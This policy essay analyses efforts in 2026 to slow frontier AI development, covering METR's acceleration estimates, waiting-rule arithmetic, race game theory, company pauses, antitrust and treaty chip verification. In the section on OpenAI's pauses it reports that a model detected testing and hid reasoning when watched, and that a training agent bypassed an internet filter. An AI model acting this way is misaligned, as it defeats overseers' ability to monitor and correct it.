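METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, but thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

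The estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. Readers can't examine these problems because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that the redacted details could show other developers how to go faster.

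Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal polls. Those who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, but they may be consistent with its own estimate. Suppose AI makes 60% of a project 12 times as fast and leaves the other 40% unchanged, perhaps because researchers have to wait for training runs. The project then takes 45% of its former time (0.4 + 0.6/12), which makes it only about 2.2 times as fast.

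The METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) made a similar estimate from the amount of code. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, using standard economic assumptions and assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the assumption about quality is a large one.

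Even a doubling in the pace of capability progress has serious consequences for safety. An alignment project that takes people two years would finish after what used to be four years' worth of progress, and the kind of model it studied might no longer be in use. Safety work would have to double in speed to keep up as well as before, or developers could halve the pace of capability progress. Halving it would be a large slowdown compared with 2026, but would only return developers to the pace of 2024 and 2025.

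The pace could rise further. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, though it wasn't confident and had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times. It agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

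Anthropic's 14-day waiting period looks very short beside these figures. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement took off. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days. He compares Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he ought to stop. The comparison is fair if developers can't detect the danger in advance at any pace of development. If tests give some warning, developing more slowly improves the chance of stopping in time, though a slowdown as small as the driver's would make little difference.

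### When a pause ends in a jump

A common objection to a pause is that it would create an overhang, a stock of unused compute or ideas that allows a sudden jump when the pause ends. Suppose the largest training run grows fourfold every year, in quarterly steps of about 1.4 times. A law then stops new runs for a year, but companies keep buying chips at the usual rate. When the law lapses, they can immediately start a run four times as large as the last one. The law would have caused no lasting delay, and developers would have skipped three smaller models they could have studied.

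The jump in training size after a pause depends on how the pause works. If companies stopped buying chips because they couldn't use them for training, they would have fewer when the pause ended. But they would still need chips to serve customers, and they could later switch those chips to training. Limiting how much larger each training run can be than the last is more dependable. If every new run after the pause could be at most 1.4 times as large as the one before, the industry would stay a year behind its old path. If each could be twice as large, it would catch up after another year, without a single big jump.

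Ideas are harder to restrict than chips. Researchers can improve their methods with small experiments during a ban on large ones, then apply all the improvements when the ban ends. METR's finding makes this part of the objection more important, because faster growth in compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. If AI systems continued to do research at twice the old speed, a year's pause in large training runs could store up two years' worth of new ideas. The stock would probably be smaller, because some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones and researchers would not yet know which.

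Anthropic's delay has this feature, since its smaller-scale research continued. But six weeks is too short to build up much of a stock. At fourfold growth a year, a six-week delay would allow the next run to be about 17% larger than planned.

A pause is most likely to end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities if it stops only large training runs, expires on a fixed date and puts no limit on the first run afterwards. Amodei's proposed waiting period avoids part of this problem because it restricts AI research done by new models while letting development continue.

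AI Impacts lists two arguments for going faster. The first is that rapid work on capability makes progress smoother, and smoothness matters more for safety than the total time available. The second is that speeding up now might force slower progress later, presumably because developers would have used up the easy gains. Both depend on the assumption that nobody can directly control the size of each advance. If a government could enforce a limit, people could have both smooth progress and more time.

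### The cost in lives

Delay can kill people, as its opponents argue. AI Impacts notes that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

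To calculate how much a year's delay would have to reduce the risk to be worthwhile, let *p* be the chance that launching a superintelligence now would kill everyone, and *m* the share of people who die each year. Assume that a safe superintelligence would prevent all later deaths, and count only people alive today.

1. If people launch it now, the expected share who survive is 1 − p.
2. If they wait a year, a share m will die first. Suppose that safety research meanwhile cuts the risk by d, to p − d. The expected share who survive is then (1 − m)(1 − p + d).
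3. Waiting saves more lives if (1 − m)(1 − p + d) is greater than 1 − p. For small values of m and d, this is very nearly the same as:

d > m(1 − p)

A person who counts only those now alive should therefore wait as long as the risk, p, is falling by more than m(1 − p) a year, where m is the share of people who die each year. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die annually, so m is 0.75%. If p is 10%, the threshold is 0.75% × 0.9, or about 0.7 percentage points. A year's delay would then be worthwhile if it brought the risk down from 10% to below about 9.3%.

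This is an illustration. Nobody knows the true value of p or how fast it would fall, but the rule can show how the best length of delay depends on both. The table assumes that safety research removes the same proportion of the remaining risk each year.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best wait if the risk starts at 10% | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 15 years |
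| 5% | None | 27 years |
| 10% | 4 years | 19 years |
| 20% | 5 years | 12 years |
| 50% | 3 years | 6 years |
| 90% | 2 years | 2 years |

Waiting longest makes sense when safety research progresses at a moderate pace. If research achieves almost nothing, people die during the wait for little benefit, and if it works very quickly, further waiting soon stops being worthwhile. Amodei's year or two would make sense if progress were very fast, and Lifland's many years if the danger were high and research were slower.

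The rule also permits risks that many people would find outrageous. If the risk starts at 10% and falls by a fifth each year, the rule calls for launching after five years, when the chance of killing everyone would still be about 3.3%. In a population of 8 billion, that is an expected loss of more than 260 million lives.

The rule also ignores the possibility that a superintelligence might prevent only some deaths, or take decades to do so. If it prevented a third of them, a year's delay would have to cut the risk by only about 0.2 percentage points to be worthwhile. If weaker AI systems improved medicine, fewer people would die during the delay. The rule counts the death of a child and the death of a 90-year-old as equal losses, and ignores both suffering and outcomes in which people survive but lose their freedom. It also assumes that a delay would work as planned, without creating an overhang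 or letting a less careful developer launch first.

An average also hides a conflict between young and old. For a 20-year-old with a 0.1% chance of dying this year, a delay is worthwhile if it cuts a 10% risk by 0.09 percentage points. For someone very old or ill with a 10% chance of dying this year, it has to cut the risk by about nine points. They might sensibly prefer different launch dates, but the same date has to apply to both.

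### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom (2026) does a much fuller version of this calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He also considers only people who already exist, and sets aside stranger possibilities, such as our living in a simulation. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, because everyone now alive will eventually die if nobody finds a way to prevent ageing.

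His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence with never launching one. Suppose that people have an average of 40 years left to live. A safe superintelligence might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, with a yearly chance of dying of about 1 in 1,400. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. Launching would increase the average person's expected lifespan if:

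(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any p below about 97%. Such a high threshold doesn't mean people should launch at once, because they could also wait until the risk was lower.

Bostrom's later models include progress in safety over time. They also allow for the possibility that people value distant years less than near ones, that life is better after superintelligence is launched, and that each extra year of a very long life is worth less than the one before. He finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Giving more weight to the worst off makes the best launch date earlier still, because many of them don't have long to live.

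For many of the values Bostrom tries, the best plan is to move quickly until a system is capable enough, then pause briefly before deploying it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A month's delay leads to about the same number of deaths whenever it happens, but it improves safety more once researchers have the actual system to study. Amodei's point about the usefulness of current models supports this reasoning. Bostrom also warns that a poorly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

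A calculation of expected lifespans can easily leave out some drawbacks of a late pause. The developer would have to stop just when its system was most valuable and most dangerous to keep running. Researchers might also find that they needed years, when everyone had planned for months. They would have missed the chance to do slower work earlier, such as building secure data centres and training inspectors. The argument for a late pause doesn't apply to tasks that take a long time and don't require the final system.

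In *AI #156 Part 2*, Mowshowitz covered the paper under the heading "A Very Bad Paper" and called it "highly disappointing". Those remarks aren't arguments, but there are good reasons to doubt that the paper's results should guide policy. The surgery comparison assumes a patient who agrees to risk their own life, whereas a superintelligence would put billions of people at risk without their consent and could end the human species.

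The results are also sensitive to how much a person values living for centuries. Suppose someone values each year 3% less than the year before. Forty certain years then have a present value of about 23 years, and a life expectancy of 1,400 years has a present value of about 33. In the simplest model, this lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to about 28%, with no change in the assumptions about the technology.

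### Counting people who don't exist yet

The choice to count only existing people makes an even larger difference. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that a utilitarian who counts future lives as much as present ones has more reason to prevent extinction than to hurry. Delay does forfeit some of the vast number of lives that a civilisation spread across many galaxies could support. But because galaxies last for billions of years, a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Bostrom calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

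The waiting rule gives the same result when it counts future people as well as those now alive. If the future would last a billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of it. With a 10% risk at launch, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than 0.9 billionths, which almost any real progress in safety would do. For someone who counts only people now alive, the cut would have to exceed about 0.7 percentage points.

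Bostrom's two papers are consistent because they concern different groups of people. He already noted in 2003 that speed matters more to someone who counts only existing people. Someone who gives future people even a little weight will usually end up nearer to the 2003 answer, because there could be so many of them. But philosophers disagree about whether a possible person who never exists has lost anything. Someone who thinks such a person loses nothing can still object to extinction because of what it would do to the living, including their hopes for their children and for what they leave behind.

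Concern for future generations doesn't justify waiting for ever, however. People face other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases, and a safe superintelligence might reduce them. Suppose these dangers carry a 0.1% yearly chance of ending humanity and a safe superintelligence would remove that risk. A year's delay would then have to cut a 10% launch risk by about 0.09 percentage points to be worthwhile, even for someone who cares mainly about the distant future. That is much less than 0.7 points, but safety research would still have to make steady progress to achieve it.

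Amodei gives three reasons for opposing a pause: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. The first would not apply to a pause that every country joined, and Mowshowitz would like him to say whether he would support such a pause if it were indefinite. If Amodei said yes, he would mainly be objecting to stopping while others continued, but if he said no, he would have to defend his estimate of how much the extra time could improve safety.

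## Whether a company can slow down while its rivals do not

Amodei objects to stopping while authoritarian states continue, and AI companies have a similar reason not to stop while their rivals continue. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) explains that every week a company holds back gives its rivals a chance to release a better model and take its customers, investors and researchers. Even if all the companies agreed that a slowdown would make AI safer, each might still refuse to go first. But Anthropic and OpenAI held back training or new models several times in the second half of 2026. Competition therefore doesn't rule out every delay, though it may rule out long ones.

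### Why two companies race when both would rather not

Suppose that only two companies, A and B, are building advanced AI, and that each cares only about its share of the future market. A catastrophe would leave no market. If both slow down, they get half each and have a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If both race, they still get half each, but the chance falls to 75%. If only one races, it gets 80% of the market and the chance is 85%. Multiplying each company's share by the chance of avoiding catastrophe gives these payoffs:

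| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A 47.5, B 47.5 | A 17, B 68 |
| A races | A 68, B 17 | A 37.5, B 37.5 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 68 instead of 47.5 if B slows down, and 37.5 instead of 17 if B races. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 37.5 each, although each would get 47.5 if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

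Suppose instead that racing is more dangerous, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe is only 55% if one company races and 40% if both do. Racing against a slow rival is now worth 44 to A, so A would rather slow down if it could trust B to do the same. But if B races, A gets 20 by racing too and only 11 by slowing down. Both companies might slow down or both might race, depending on what each expects the other to do.

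Companies need a rule with penalties when the danger looks modest, because each would gain by breaking a promise to slow down, but when it looks severe they mainly need to be sure that the others will slow down too. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, spoke as if he thought the danger was severe. In January 2026 an interviewer asked him whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause, and he answered "I think so", according to Shapira, in *Special Report*. Hassabis added that the coordination would be hard, and his answer didn't commit him to anything because nobody was offering him such a pause.

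### More teams, and teams that can see each other

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between any number of teams. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. Its AI then avoids disaster with probability *s*. The teams' "enmity", *e*, ranges from 0, where a team values a rival's safe success as much as its own, to 1, where it gets nothing from a rival's safe success.

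Suppose skill is spread evenly between 0 and μ, and no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. With n teams, each one's best choice is:

s = μ / (n·e), up to a maximum of 1

More teams make the race more dangerous because a team's own carelessness hurts it only if it wins, and with more rivals it wins less often. If every team knows everyone's skill, the runner-up will drop all its precautions to win, and the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead allows:

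s = (leader's skill − runner-up's skill) / e, up to a maximum of 1

With μ and e both set to 1, the chance that the race ends in disaster is:

| Teams | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Everyone knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

In this version, letting the teams see each other's progress increases the danger as much as adding another team. Armstrong and colleagues found the effect of information surprising. A team that doesn't know where it stands may already be well ahead, so it has some reason to be careful. A leader that can see a close rival cuts safety until it is only just in front. Reducing enmity makes the race much safer. If enmity, e, falls to 0.5, two teams that know nothing about each other choose full safety.

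The percentages aren't forecasts, and the model doesn't allow the teams to make an agreement. To reach one, companies have to reveal some of their progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that publishing the company's internal measurements gives competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. He thinks the need for shared safety measures outweighs that disadvantage. Judging by the model, he is right only if an agreement follows.

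### What the companies promised

OpenAI made the most ambitious promise in its 2018 charter, which says that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. The company has never publicly invoked this clause, and doing so would mean declaring a rival both ahead and trustworthy.

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI had weakened its own rules in 2025, when it said it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar requirements.

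Anthropic's change closely matches the formula for teams that can see each other, in which a company is only as careful as its lead allows. The change honestly describes the pressure on the company, but it makes a pause least likely in a close race, when the model predicts the most danger.

### What the companies did

OpenAI's pauses began after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. On 7 August it said it had stopped any internal work on GPT-6 Astra, its new model, if the work didn't meet stricter controls, according to Reuters. On 18 August it announced that it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported. OpenAI's account, *Path to Astra*, says its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) stayed on hold until 28 August.

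OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. Outside testers had found that the model detected about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. According to 80,000 Hours, they told OpenAI before the release that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe. The pause had given the testers time to reach a conclusion, but it didn't oblige OpenAI to act on it.

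On 20 September an agent in training got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. Days later, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests. By early December OpenAI had released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz called the latest frontier model in *AI #197*. Shelving GPT-6.1 therefore set OpenAI's customers back by about two months at most.

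Anthropic said on 31 August that over the summer it had also halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In November it announced the six-week training delay and the 14-day wait. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic had also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work was still unsatisfactory in January.

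Other companies did less, at least in public. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry didn't need to slow down. Google announced its next frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September and restricted access at first, which slows the spread of a model but not the development of the next one. Google is not publicly known to have delayed any training for safety. Online, a policy lead at Google DeepMind mocked the idea of a coordinated slowdown, and Shapira complains that this leaves it unclear whether Hassabis was speaking for the company.

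None of the pauses at OpenAI or Anthropic depended on a rival pausing too. They are good evidence that a leading company can stop for weeks when it finds a fault in its own systems, but much weaker evidence that one would stop for a year to let the science catch up.

### What six weeks costs a leader

If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay to all its progress would use up about half of that lead. If it were only one month ahead, it would end up about two weeks behind. Its smaller research projects continued, so the delay probably set it back by less than six weeks.

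Häggström calculates that six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. That is very little time for alignment research that may take years, but a company with a three-month lead would lose nearly all of it if its rivals didn't wait too.

Häggström's figure of 84 days also depends on his generous assumption that no progress happens during the waits. But Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would have made them 1.3 times as fast, they can do in 14 days with the old one what would have taken about 11 days with the new one. Each wait then delays progress by around three days, and six waits delay it by less than three weeks. This makes the policy less of a burden for Anthropic and even less useful for safety.

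Six of the 90-day waits that Amodei suggests requiring by law would total 540 days, about six times the assumed lead, so Anthropic understandably hasn't adopted them alone. Häggström thinks this is no excuse, and that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or prevent it, whatever competitors do.

### Antitrust law

Companies could avoid the dilemma by agreeing to slow down together, but that might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that slows down on its own has made no such agreement. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the country's largest carmakers for conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled.

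A good motive may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court rejected this defence because it amounted to claiming that competition itself was unreasonable. An AI company could argue that it was limiting a danger rather than competition, but it couldn't be confident of winning.

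Governments can remove this obstacle. Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, and the Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. Companies are also generally free to lobby together for a law limiting how fast they develop AI. Under such a law, each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its rivals.

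### Shareholders and embedded evaluators

Anthropic has also had to satisfy public investors since it listed on the Nasdaq in November. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* raises the question of whether a public company would accept a cap on its development. The first evidence is mildly encouraging. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and the price briefly fell below that. On the morning of 30 November, when Amodei announced the wait and gave details of the training delay, the shares rose about 8% to $98.85, according to The Straits Times. Investors clearly didn't panic, though other news could explain one morning's rise, and the prospectus had already mentioned a delay.

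Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public interest against shareholders' returns. This protects directors who choose caution but doesn't require them to be cautious.

Embedded evaluators could help with trust, since a rival has no reason to match a pause it suspects is fake. Amodei says outside evaluators have begun work inside Anthropic, and Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI now allows some form of the same arrangement. The race model suggests that evaluators should ideally confirm that a company has stopped training without revealing how capable its models are. METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic went partway toward this, though it still disclosed an estimate of how fast the company was improving. Evaluators at these two companies also can't show whether a third has paused.

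### A common ceiling

OpenAI would prefer a limit that all developers accept together. Pachocki proposes that developers promise not to go below a certain perplexity until they reach a milestone in understanding or monitoring AI. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. On OpenAI's main test, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model reached about 0.76 and began to solve open problems in mathematics. OpenAI expects the next transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

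Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, endorsed OpenAI's proposal and said that his company's base model scored 0.819, according to Head Topics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026). If the ceiling were 0.70, OpenAI could lower its score by another 0.06 and Microsoft by about 0.12. A common ceiling restrains the leader first and lets followers catch up, so OpenAI's proposal is more credible than a rule that would have restrained only its rivals, and Microsoft's support is less impressive.

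The measure also misses a lot. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is far more capable. The improvement came from training after the stage that perplexity measures. A METR employee quoted there, speaking for himself, still prefers perplexity to a limit on compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

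On 30 November Altman and Brockman again called for common limits, in response to Amodei, who had just announced a small step that Anthropic would take alone. OpenAI's proposal was larger but depended on everyone else taking part.

### The argument over stopping alone

By then, people who wanted AI to slow down had been arguing for a month about whether a careful company should stop. Alexander's essay *Against SURA* had started the argument. Mowshowitz quotes his main complaint about stopping unilaterally and raising awareness (SURA), which is that it leaves "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

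If a global pause proves impossible, Alexander's second choice is a pause agreed between the most careful companies. If that fails too, he falls back on what he calls Plan C. In Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum summarises it in four steps:

1. The careful companies race, and widen their lead over the careless ones as much as they can.
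2. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, the careful companies pause together.
3. They put all their effort into making one system safe.
4. They release it at the last moment before a careless company catches up.

Buterin thinks this is equivalent to open nationalism about AI, in which people say they are the good side and must therefore build it first. He cites Alexander's earlier idea that people should prefer methods that work better for those in the right. Honest argument is such a method, since true claims are easier to support, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. Racing is like violence in this respect, because a careless company that believes it is careful can follow Plan C as easily as a careful one. If every company reasoned this way, all of them would race.

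This is a serious objection to Plan C as a general rule. Alexander replies that he also favours bargains that benefit everyone, and denies only that people should surrender when bargaining fails. He and Buterin therefore disagree mainly about what to do once bargaining has failed, and in late 2026 the companies had hardly tried to reach an agreement.

### Irving's conditional pause

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026), who helped invent AI debate, argues that Alexander attacks a permanent stop and ignores better kinds of unilateral pause. Alexander had made a similar complaint in an earlier Astral Codex Ten dialogue, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, which mocked opponents who hear a proposal for a mutual pause and keep attacking a unilateral one.

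In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its small-scale capabilities research too. It defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with rivals, and offers to adapt and strengthen that definition with other companies and countries. It moves its staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If the pause doesn't lead others to follow, the company resumes training.

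A temporary pause can be worthwhile even if rivals are much less likely to follow than a permanent stop would require. Suppose humanity's chance of survival is 90% if everyone pauses and 60% if the careful company keeps racing with its full lead. If no rival follows, the chance is 55% if the company pauses and then resumes with half its lead, and 40% if it drops out for good. A permanent stop is then better than racing only if rivals are more than 40% likely to follow, while a temporary pause is better if they are more than about 14% likely to follow.

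Rivals might just wait for the pause to end. In the first payoff table, a company that races while the other is paused gets 68 instead of 47.5, a gain of 20.5. Once the other resumes, both get 37.5, so the company gets 10 less in every later round than if both had slowed down. If each round has the same payoffs, joining the pause is better for the company only if it expects at least three more rounds. The threat to resume therefore works best early in the race and hardly at all near the end. This is also a problem for Plan C, in which the careful companies pause only near the end.

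Irving also denies that companies would find a conditional pause easier to accept than a simple one. They would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals were doing and why, and companies don't usually act on such evidence. For example, if a rival stopped its largest runs but continued small experiments, the first company would have to decide whether that counted as a pause. Embedded evaluators could settle some of these questions. Lawyers might also worry that a public offer to stay paused if competitors do the same looks like an invitation to collude.

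### What a careful leader is worth

Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, wrote in September that "You can’t do safety from second place" (quoted in Shapira, 2026, *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*). Amodei makes a more moderate claim. He says Anthropic's strategy, the "Race to the Top", is to set an example that others feel pressure to copy, not to build safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he says, those companies usually become more interested in the practice.

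Amodei concedes that a company can also influence its rivals to some extent from behind, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Rivals have copied at least one practice, since OpenAI quickly matched the promise to admit embedded evaluators. But admitting evaluators does little to reduce a company's lead. A long wait would reduce it much more, so whether rivals copied one would be a better test of his theory.

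Alexander thinks that a really good version of Plan C would have at least a 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, finds it "extremely wild" to expect one company to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. If alignment needs two more years, a 12-month lead provides half of that time and a three-month lead provides an eighth. If it needs many years, as Lifland believes, no company is likely to have a long enough lead.

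Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that people should prepare for a global pause to fail, and calls this Alexander's best point. He thinks success under Plan C would mean combining imperfect safety methods until AI could take over the alignment research. That might work, but the companies could carry it out badly, or align a superintelligence and then use it disastrously. He expects that reasonable calls to stop will help even if the race continues. Pressure from company staff is one way they could help. Noahpinion reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies signed a letter asking the government to help develop tools for pacing AI, and that the official OpenAI and Anthropic accounts supported it.

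### Whether other people's building it is an excuse

Some of the disagreement is moral, and better estimates wouldn't settle it. Mowshowitz rejects the argument that a harmful act is fine because someone else would do it anyway. Alexander answers with comparisons, which Pace (2026) reproduces in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. Alexander hates war but wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender or its soldiers to desert. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but doesn't think one should disarm while its enemies stay armed.

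Pace offers different comparisons. In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the government of Mexico, and a group of citizens builds its own army to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy later. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them too. In another, a company that works on AI safety starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than a competitor's.

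Each set of comparisons depends on an assumption the other side disputes. Alexander's work only if careful developers have a good chance of controlling or aligning a superintelligence, because one that nobody could control would endanger its makers as much as anyone else. Ukraine's army, by contrast, doesn't threaten to destroy Ukraine by existing, and a warhead doesn't choose its own targets. Pace's example of Mexico includes a government strong enough to arrest both groups. No authority has yet shown that it has that kind of power over the AI companies, and Alexander's fallback is meant for a world without such an authority.

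The excuse also depends on the factual claim that a company's departure would barely slow its rivals. Amodei's admission that a leader speeds up the whole field counts against this. If OpenAI and Google improve faster because they are chasing Anthropic, they might improve more slowly if it stopped, even without agreeing to. But they might also hire its researchers and take its customers, and so lose little time. A conditional pause would provide some evidence about which effect is larger, though the leader would lose perhaps half its advantage.

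## Whether states can agree to slow down and check that others do

A government can make every company within its borders slow down at once, so no careful company has to go first. But governments face the same problem with one another. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the US and China paused but no one else did, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. A longer slowdown therefore needs nearly every country to take part, and countries that distrust one another will want to check that the others have slowed down.

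### Why a treaty would limit computing power

AI chips are easier for inspectors to track than ideas because they are expensive physical objects that come from a few suppliers. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, according to Scher and colleagues. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on them. Two or three companies dominate the market for the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a small number of factories could therefore record almost every new chip as it left. Aguirre thinks manufacturers could also build limits on use into the chips, as phone makers do with security features. China is developing its own supply chain, so monitoring may get harder.

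Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Satellites can spot their power lines, substations and waste heat. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and colleagues put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that treaty proposals use as a unit of computing power. They think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

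A determined state might still hide a large data centre. Some naval reactors produce over 100 megawatts, so a secret data centre might not need the public grid. Some people have suggested putting one under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated how easy such sites would be to detect, and that it was unclear whether they could be large enough to train a frontier model.

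Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes how the research organisation Epoch AI searched permits, company documents and satellite images for the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI identified the buildings that house 15% of the chips and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, which leaves up to 4.5 million with no known owner. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but a country can't confirm that its rival has declared every chip unless it knows how many the rival has. If governments could track all new chips, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the treaty began.

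*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors could also question suppliers of specialised data-centre equipment and check building designs for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors already do. A state could make inspections less useful by spreading its AI training over many small sites, but a whistleblower or records tracking each chip from the factory could still expose it.

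### How better algorithms weaken the limit

As researchers improve their methods, developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability. If the requirement falls by a factor of k each year, a hidden cluster needs only 1/k^t as many chips after t years. After two years, that is one-ninth as many chips if the requirement falls threefold each year, or one thirty-sixth if it falls sixfold.

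The table starts with a system that takes 100,000 chips to train, and assumes that training always takes the same length of time. The last column uses 16 chips because Scher and colleagues would leave clusters up to that size unmonitored.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips needed after two years | Time until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 25,000 | 12.6 years |
| 3-fold | 11,100 | 8.0 years |
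| 6-fold | 2,800 | 4.9 years |
| 10-fold | 1,000 | 3.8 years |
| 60-fold | 28 | 2.1 years |

Researchers disagree about which row is most accurate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold fall each year. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of three- to sixtyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models directly and finds falls of twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, though the researchers consider that method quite unreliable.

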